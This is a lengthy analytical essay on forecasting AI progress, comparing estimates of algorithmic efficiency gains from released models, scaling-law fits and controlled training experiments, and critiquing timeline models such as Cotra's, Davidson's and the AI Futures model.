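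A forum forecast from early 2026 predicted self-improving AI in 2033, based on the length of tasks AI could complete. Its author estimated that AI could reliably finish tasks that take a person an hour or two, and that this length doubled every six months. The author took the smallest useful improvement to an AI system to be one conference paper, about a year of human work, and expected AI to reach that length after seven years of doubling. But a working year is about 2,000 hours, which is only 10 or 11 doublings away, so the same assumptions give about 2031. Seven years is 14 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into roughly eight working years.

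The same author also tried to estimate how fast progress would be after 2033. The first estimate was a takeoff lasting months. After finding a mistake, the author changed it to a doubling time of about a million years, and then to about a century under a different assumption about how much each paper contributes. These revisions did not change the date of the capability threshold.

### Models that replace the fixed rate

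Cotra's forecast assumed that efficiency would grow on a schedule, regardless of what AI could do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) kept her way of setting the threshold but dropped the schedule. He defined AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his full report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he simulates software research, hardware research and spending on training runs. In the simulation, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute rises, which speeds up further gains.

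With Davidson's preferred settings, the model forecast AGI around 2040. Alexander gives 2043 for this model and 2053 for Cotra's version, so allowing AI to help with the research moved the forecast about a decade earlier.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 also sets its threshold without reference to the brain, using METR's time horizons instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess what time horizon an "automated coder" (AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff) would need, then estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

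The model now calculates the rate. Human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments together produce research. Research improves software efficiency, though each further gain is harder to find. More efficient software, trained with more physical compute, yields AI that programs better and has better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. That AI then does part of the next round of research. This loop can raise the growth rate, but the rate can also fall if the supply of chips, money or researchers stops growing.

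Kokotajlo and Lifland each run the model with their own settings and then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for a "superhuman AI researcher" able to replace all human researchers. Lifland's settings gave late 2030 for the coder, and he moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of none before 2085.

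The dates still depend on the assumed shape of the trend. Both of them think each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo assumes a steady exponential instead, his model's date for the automated coder moves five years later, to 2034. A steady exponential at the faster pace of recent systems, with the horizon doubling every four months, gives 2030. He doubts this pace will last, because he thinks much of it came from expanding one kind of training faster than companies can sustain.

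Feedback also brought a new kind of error. The same group's earlier model, published in April 2025 with a scenario called *AI 2027*, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone. The December model gives December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* accounts for the five years as follows:

- AI gives less help to researchers before the milestone (about two years).
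- Computing power and staff at the leading company grow more slowly (about one year).
- Experiments need compute as well as labour (about one year).
- The authors updated other settings, mostly those for the time horizon (about one year).

Part of the first item was a conceptual mistake. The April model had an implicit assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back. A bug that exaggerated the usefulness of partly capable AI added to the error. Kokotajlo and Lifland say these corrections moved their forecast more than new evidence about AI systems did.

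The December model leaves open whether the feedback threshold is met. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, improving research taste alone, without more compute or better programming, makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

### Rate, threshold or investment

Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, and a little over three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from efficiency. Efficiency grew 3.0-fold a year, while she expected 1.3-fold, so the actual growth factor was about 2.3 times her forecast. For physical compute, it was about 1.3 times her forecast, mainly because she did not account for developers extending their training runs. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close.

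In John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, the threshold mattered at least as much as the growth rate. Crox arrived at about 2030, which Alexander presents as the result of entering the correct growth rates, but faster growth alone moved the model's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the threshold about 10,000-fold, from 10^36 to roughly 10^32 FLOP, which alone would have moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, before he allowed for growth to slow.

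It was also much less well supported. Crox got the lower threshold by guessing that AI in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and working forward from there. A forecaster can correct a rate by measuring it, but until AI reaches the threshold, any correction to the threshold is usually another judgement.

The hardware forecasts left out growth in investment, so their dates were too late if their thresholds were right. The computing that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. A company that raises its budget a thousandfold gains ten doublings, and so can buy a brain's worth of computing 20 years sooner. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* gives 4.6 million dollars as the estimated cost of training GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI estimated 61 million for the largest run of 2023. Spending thus rose 13-fold in three years, while Moore's law would have increased the computing bought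 per dollar less than threefold.

Moravec's forecast of 2010 is the clearest case of the opposite error, because the date passed without the forecast coming true. Hardware forecasts tended to treat matching the brain's computing power as nearly the whole task, which made their dates too early, and to ignore rising budgets, which made them too late. Solomonoff assumed a slow rate of improvement, which concealed his omission of the software problem. A date that looks reasonable can therefore come from a calculation with two serious mistakes, and correcting only one, such as his halving time, can move the date further from the truth.

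## Rates estimated from released models

The yearly tripling of efficiency that exposed the error in Cotra's forecast is itself an estimate, because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the release dates, training compute and test scores of released models. Some track the least compute that has reached a fixed score. Others fit an equation in which performance depends on compute and the calendar year. Their estimates range from less than one doubling of efficiency a year to almost six.

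### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The least-compute method has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a passing score.
2. List the models that reach this score, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Discard every model that used more compute than an earlier one on the list.
4. Plot the rest on a logarithmic scale and draw a straight line through them. Its slope is the rate at which the compute requirement falls.

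Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% as the target, counting a network as correct on an image if the right label was among its five best guesses. They retrained open-source versions of later networks and counted the operations each needed to reach that target. Only five of those networks set a new record for efficiency. The first, GoogLeNet, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. The last, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less, and that reduction over seven years gives the doubling time of 16 months.

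The result depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. This often raised the measured efficiency of later networks two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

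Efficiency improved faster on some other tasks. On a test of English-to-French translation, the 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

The choice of passing score can matter more than any of this. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that choosing an easy or a hard score could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Early networks could have reached an easy score with a little more compute but might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better methods appear to have saved far more compute when the score is hard. A rate measured at one score is therefore not a general rate, even for image recognition.

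### A scaling law with a time term

The other method uses models at every level of performance. It starts from a scaling law, an equation for how a model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Ho and colleagues (2024) took theirs from work by Jordan Hoffmann and others:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate from data.

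Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that this effect grows exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a base year Y0:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−g(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−h(Y − Y0)).

The new constants g and h measure how fast better methods shrink the two error terms. To read off a doubling time, take the last term. A year of progress multiplies it by e^(−h). Using x times as much text divides it by x^β. The two have the same effect when x = e^(h/β), so the effective amount of text doubles in a time

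T_D = (β/h) × ln 2.

In the same way, the effective size of the model doubles in a time T_N = (α/g) × ln 2. Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If effective text doubled every 12 months and effective size every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, which is the paper's central estimate. The 12- and 28-month figures are only illustrative. Small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from one term to the other while changing the total less.

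The rate is therefore the improvement that comes with each year divided by the improvement that comes with more data or larger models. If the fit understates how much scale helps, it attributes some of the gains from scale to better methods. Most of the disagreement about these estimates is about how much scale helps.

Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They could use 231 of these models, released between 2012 and 2023 and tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave an estimate of 8.4 months, with the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months reported earlier. They also calculated how long algorithmic progress takes to reduce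 loss as much as doubling compute does, and got 8.6 months.

The dataset is small for an equation this flexible. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, leaving a little over half the models, the central estimate barely changed, at 8.8 months. But the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not conclude from the reduced sample that methods had improved at all.

Erdil and Besiroglu had already used a similar approach for image recognition. They gathered more than 100 models tested on ImageNet, the same image collection that Hernandez and Brown used, and fitted accuracy as the product of two S-curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. They estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of about four to 25 months. The least-compute method had given a halving time of 16 months, nearly twice as long.

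### Estimates from newer models

Ho's 2024 data end in 2023 and leave out post-training. Extending them is difficult because tests go out of date, often within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then wrote a model's capability as

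C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. Only three families qualified, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about sixfold a year. Used individually, the two older families would have given fourfold and fivefold, and LLaMA 3.1, which had a lower k, 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the range was one- to 50-fold. When they followed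 the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

Aaron Scher of MIRI returned to the least-compute method in December 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and fitted a separate line for each of several passing scores. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. These are rates of catch-up, not of progress at the frontier. For the following year, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of two- to 200-fold.

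Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a slower rate of algorithmic progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*: threefold a year, with an interval of two- to 40-fold. They modelled METR's time horizons as a function of training compute and algorithms.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to achieve a given test result fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, the paper used only openly available models, which reduced the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year. The estimate covers inference, so it can't show how much training compute a more capable model would need. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger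 and reasoned at greater length.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. It uses the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are a little under 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5-fold a year.

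The estimated gain had already reached 7.8-fold by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so the last period added nothing to the 7.5-fold total. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold over the whole span. The gain is 1.7-fold for the half of those models with less training compute and 51-fold for the half with more. The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

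*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates, including the 8.4-month estimate for language models and the nine-month estimate for images. It also finds that inference costs, adjusted for hardware, have fallen at close to the rate for pre-training (the main training run). The agreement is reassuring, but the inference estimate is based on only two tests and a few open models over a short period.

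Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed most of this evidence in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post. His best guess for the rate of progress, counting all training compute and including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | What the rate measures | Growth per year | Interval or range | Doubling time |
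|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given accuracy on images | 2.5-fold | doubling in 4 to 25 months (95%) | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a given error on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 7.6 months |
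| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a given score, hardware removed | 3-fold | none given | 7.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute, progress shared by all developers | 3.5-fold | none given | 6.7 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability, distilled models excluded | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI (Scher) | Training compute to catch up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) | 2 to 3 months |
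| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training compute, better data and post-training included | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months |

Anson Ho thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that so many different approaches point to rapid progress. He also notes that the openly available gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The difference implies algorithmic progress of two- to fivefold a year. But the approaches are not independent, because several use Epoch AI's data, and he grants that they mostly share the same weaknesses.

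He finds his own figure hard to explain, too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in that time, but the two designs don't look that different. Better training data and innovations that save more compute at larger scale may each explain some of the improvement.

### Missing compute, targeted tests and distilled models

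Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for large proprietary models. Their main conclusion, that compute drives performance at the frontier, held when they left those models out, but a study that must fit a separate line for each passing score can't leave out many models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold saving each month would be a 244-million-fold saving, a figure that reflects two companies' choices rather than a year of research.

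Scher's lines are similarly fragile. The line for a score of 45 falls about 30,000-fold a year, while the line for a score of 50 falls only about twofold. The least-compute method also selects for errors, because a model looks like a record if its compute has been underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave rates around 200-fold until he corrected mistaken entries in the database. One critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1, both thought to be inefficient for their compute, were responsible for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The method is therefore noisy, but those two models don't explain the high rates.

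Test scores can overstate progress when developers train towards a particular test or when its questions leak into the training data. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was 11-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Anson Ho would lower his estimate only slightly for this reason, because models do improve on tasks outside the tests, but he says he can't quantify the effect.

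In the 2025 paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped models they knew to be distilled, because the compute for the final training run leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Scher sees no reason to drop them when the question is how quickly others can catch up, because anyone catching up will use existing models if they can. Both choices make sense for the question each study asks. Excluding distilled models is better for a projection to the first AI system able to do AI research, because that projection concerns the frontier, but it is hard to do thoroughly because developers often don't disclose distillation.

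The two papers also differ on which method is more reliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues ran a version of the least-compute method and got about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they considered it less reliable than their main estimate. Scher correctly replied that k in their main estimate comes from only 12 models, fewer than his method uses.

Post-training could bias the estimates either way. Ho's 2024 paper excludes it, so its rate is too low as a measure of all software progress. Later studies include some of the gains from post-training, because the models they test have been through it, but mostly leave out the compute it used, so their rates are too high. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more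 compute on each answer, and a study that counts only training compute treats the higher score as an efficiency gain. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out for this reason.

### Laboratories of different quality

A more basic objection concerns the ratio that the scaling-law method uses to estimate the rate of progress. Ho's 2024 equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe, because it would mean, for example, that no AI company had better algorithms in 2025 than another, or than a university. Differences in methods distort the estimate mainly if they are related to scale. They are likely to be related, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after finding out, perhaps in small trials, how well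 their methods work.

Whitfill simplified the equation to its data term and took logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − h × (Y − Y0) − β × ε.

Here ε is how far a developer's methods are above or below the trend for that year. The researcher fitting the equation knows L, D and Y but not ε. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate, h/β, is too low. If they use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

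Either could be true. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at algorithms. But a company with a clear lead in algorithms could release the best model without paying for a huge dataset. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

Whitfill roughly estimated the size of this problem by comparing two values of β. In experiments that hold methods fixed, which rules out such selection, β is about 0.37, while Ho's fit gave about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the fit would overstate the rate about ninefold, and the true doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

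Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study and a true rate of 45% a year, or one doubling about every 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods, the fit returned 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it returned 93%, a doubling time of about nine months, which is close to what Ho and colleagues reported. The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously. But the simulation does show that a moderate negative correlation could make progress look twice as fast as it is.

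Anson Ho accepted that Whitfill's objection was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own 2024 paper. He still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because the other approaches also give fast rates. That reply is only partly convincing, because the objection applies to almost any estimate from released models.

Two of the later studies reduce the problem. The 2025 paper estimates k within families of models that share the same methods, so the effect of a better algorithm isn't mistaken for the effect of compute, but it covers only three families. Mertens and colleagues give each developer its own constant, which removes any lasting difference between companies. These differences were as large as 61-fold among developers of smaller models. But efficiency also varied about 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same developer, after allowing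 for release date. The bias therefore remains if a company gives more compute to its more promising designs. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. He also suggests looking for events that changed a developer's compute but not its methods.

### Where a yearly doubling falls

A yearly doubling is slower than every central estimate in the table except Hernandez and Brown's, which concerns image recognition up to 2019. It is near the bottom of Ho's 2024 interval and exactly at the bottom of the 80% interval that Anson Ho gave in 2026. Assuming it for language models is cautious by the standards of this literature, but it isn't a safe minimum. If Whitfill's first-pass correction were even half right, efficiency would double only about every three years. The highest rates do little to rule out such slow progress, because they measure catch-up.

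None of these estimates supports projecting a doubling rate several decades ahead. The longest language series covers 11 years, and the series from Scher and from Mertens and colleagues each cover about two and a half. The scaling-law studies assume a constant rate rather than establish one. When Mertens and colleagues let the level differ freely between periods, all the shared progress came early.

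These data also include no period in which methods improved while compute stayed constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress is partly a by-product of investment in compute. From this assumption and the steady growth of both compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, they derive that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, in which growth slows, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

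Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental support for this theory as limited, and the theory may overstate the link. But released models can't show that the link is weak, because they all come from a period of rapid growth in compute. That growth has to slow over several decades, and a forecaster who keeps the doubling time fixed is assuming that the slowdown won't affect it, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

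## Rates measured in controlled training experiments

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by training models from scratch with fixed compute and data, changing only the method. But these experiments are small, because the researchers who publish them can afford only a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a leading model.

### Removing one innovation at a time

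In an ablation, a researcher trains a model with and without an innovation and compares the losses. The researcher then converts the difference into a compute-equivalent gain, which is 1.4 if the model without the innovation needs 1.4 times as much compute to match the model with it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), a team at MIT reverted one modern feature at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than GPT-2. They tried several learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

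| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the network, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU (the function each artificial neuron applies) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

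The changes also save less compute together than their separate gains imply. The team undid four of them at once to build a "Retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.43 times less compute than the Retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes, and a forecaster who multiplies the gains announced in separate papers will overestimate progress. The announced gains are also too high individually. The team found that papers introducing an innovation report much larger gains than later papers that test it.

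*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes similar tests by Josephson's group at the University of Chicago on a larger model, a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters. Three changes together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up the calculations without reducing their number, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the MIT figures. Neither group found anything close to the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

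### Gains that grow with the training run

The largest change to language models between 2012 and 2023, the years the MIT team set out to explain, was the switch to transformers from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. The MIT team found that the modern transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes about 10^15 FLOP. (A revised version of the paper gives 7.9.) They then added estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested:

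- twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word
- threefold for better data
- 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units

The total was about 60-fold, which left a factor of more than 350 to explain.

Much of the missing factor appeared when the team trained both designs at eight sizes. At a loss of 4.4, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's advantage had grown from 6.28-fold to 26-fold. The reason is that its loss falls more steeply as compute grows. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a, then setting the two losses equal gives a gain that grows as

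f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

The two measured points imply an exponent of about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

The second scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model's size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The MIT team calculated the effect of this change but did not test it by experiment. By its calculation, following the 2020 advice makes little difference at around 10^20 FLOP but wastes almost nine-tenths of the compute at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

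At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the team's figure for the frontier in 2025, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846, Chinchilla scaling nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5, including an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts models. The team attributes 91% of the progress, in logarithmic terms, to the first two changes, which are scale-dependent. For 2012 to 2023, the team estimates a gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. This is a doubling about every ten months, fairly close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

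Almost all of these totals come from extrapolation. The team trained transformers with at most about 10^18 FLOP and LSTMs with less than 10^17, so the 2025 figure extrapolates across five or six orders of magnitude of compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation and notes that the scale-dependence could itself depend on scale. A line through the two measured advantages reaches about 14,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. If the upper measurement had been 20-fold instead of 26-fold, the line would reach about 3,300-fold, and if it had been 33-fold, about 50,000-fold.

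Errors of that size are plausible because LSTMs are hard to tune. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one of the team's LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. The team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. If the larger LSTMs were tuned less well than the smaller ones, the transformer's advantage would seem to grow with scale even if it didn't.

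Other studies lend the result some support. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also have the steeper slope in speech recognition. Extrapolating the MIT result to the compute of 2017 gives transformers a 91-fold advantage, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold, and Josephson's group 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. This evidence makes it fairly likely that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't establish whether the gain at 10^23 FLOP is 3,000-fold or 50,000-fold.

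### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a new, scale-dependent method appears in year 0, when it needs a tenth of the compute that the old one needs at the largest scale developers use. Its advantage doubles whenever compute quadruples. Developers quadruple their compute each year for five years and then stop increasing it, and nobody discovers anything else.

| Year | Compute in the largest run | Advantage over the old method | Change in one year |
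|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10-fold | |
| 1 | 4 | 20-fold | doubles |
| 2 | 16 | 40-fold | doubles |
| 3 | 64 | 80-fold | doubles |
| 4 | 256 | 160-fold | doubles |
| 5 | 1,024 | 320-fold | doubles |
| 6 | 1,024 | 320-fold | none |

A forecaster who compares each year's largest model with the old method sees efficiency double every year for five years. If compute had kept growing, a gap of 10^6 in effective compute would have closed in 6.6 years, as in the earlier calculation. For compute that stayed flat from the start, the earlier calculation gave 20 years, but in this example the gap would never close, because growth in compute was also causing the growth in efficiency.

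The measured rate also depends on the baseline. The MIT team calculates that the efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year as training runs get larger. The same models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

Actual progress falls between steady discovery and this example. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the MIT results to estimate what progress would have been at constant compute. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven.

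The 155-fold gain implies a rate close to the yearly doubling that simple projections assume, but it is poor support for them because nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers, which happened once. Without that switch, the remaining 2.5-fold gain implies that efficiency doubled about every six years. The 155-fold figure is also uncertain. In one passage, the MIT team estimates only about 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP over ten years, or a doubling about every 28 months.

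Scale-dependent gains could account for a larger share of progress than the MIT team thought. The team treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two later studies in which it grows with compute. The gain was sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ, but both make recent progress look more dependent on growth in compute.

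A reader of a forum post about the MIT results raised a good objection to using them to explain away Ho's estimate. Ho's data include small and large models from the same years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the statistical fit should have shown no progress. The reader conceded that the results are very noisy because compute and release date are so closely correlated in the data. Still, the objection shows that scale-dependence is only one possible explanation for the published rate.

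Slow progress at constant compute in the past also doesn't establish how fast it would be in the future. Forethought points out that if new kinds of improvement become available at each level of compute, many might remain to be found if compute were frozen at a much higher level. Extrapolating from past gains at 10^18 FLOP could then overestimate or underestimate future progress.

### Better data or better algorithms

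How much of the improvement came from data is a separate question from scale-dependence. The main example in Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares two open language models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Millidge considers their designs and training methods practically identical, and he attributes Qwen3's far better performance to its training data. Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset that includes much machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

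Millidge also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from AI laboratories. This spending shows that developers value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. He admits that he is relying mainly on experience and presents no detailed evidence. He proposes settling the question by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with the same compute for every run.

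*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment much like that one. The experimenters chose one open training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text was OpenWebText, about nine billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained program picked out as useful from a scrape of the whole web. Losses on different text aren't comparable, so they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

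Six years of improvements in data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, or 1.51-fold a year. Six years of improvements in training recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase, or 1.24-fold a year. Together, they had the same effect as increasing compute 1.57-fold a year, which is a doubling about every 18 months.

The combined gain is about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate figures of 12 and 3.7. The experimenters describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up. But the savings in compute clearly don't multiply, just as they didn't in the MIT ablations, so multiplying a rate for data by a rate for algorithms overstates the total.

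The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but the balance could change for larger ones. The experimenters suggest that careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models can tolerate lower-quality text, and if filtering leaves too little of it, developers have to train on the same pages many times. Much of the work on recipes was also meant to keep very large training runs stable, which matters little in small runs. The results also depend on which dataset is chosen for each year. The Pile, which is newer and more varied than OpenWebText, did much worse, probably because the tests cover ordinary English prose, not patents or computer code.

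The two explanations may apply to different measurements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steve Byrnes notes that Anson Ho's 2024 estimate measured how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better training data helps only slightly with that, so it can't explain much of the 8.4-month doubling time, but scale-dependence might. Data probably matters more for estimates from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, since developers choose data to improve those abilities. Ho isn't convinced that this explains the whole difference, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

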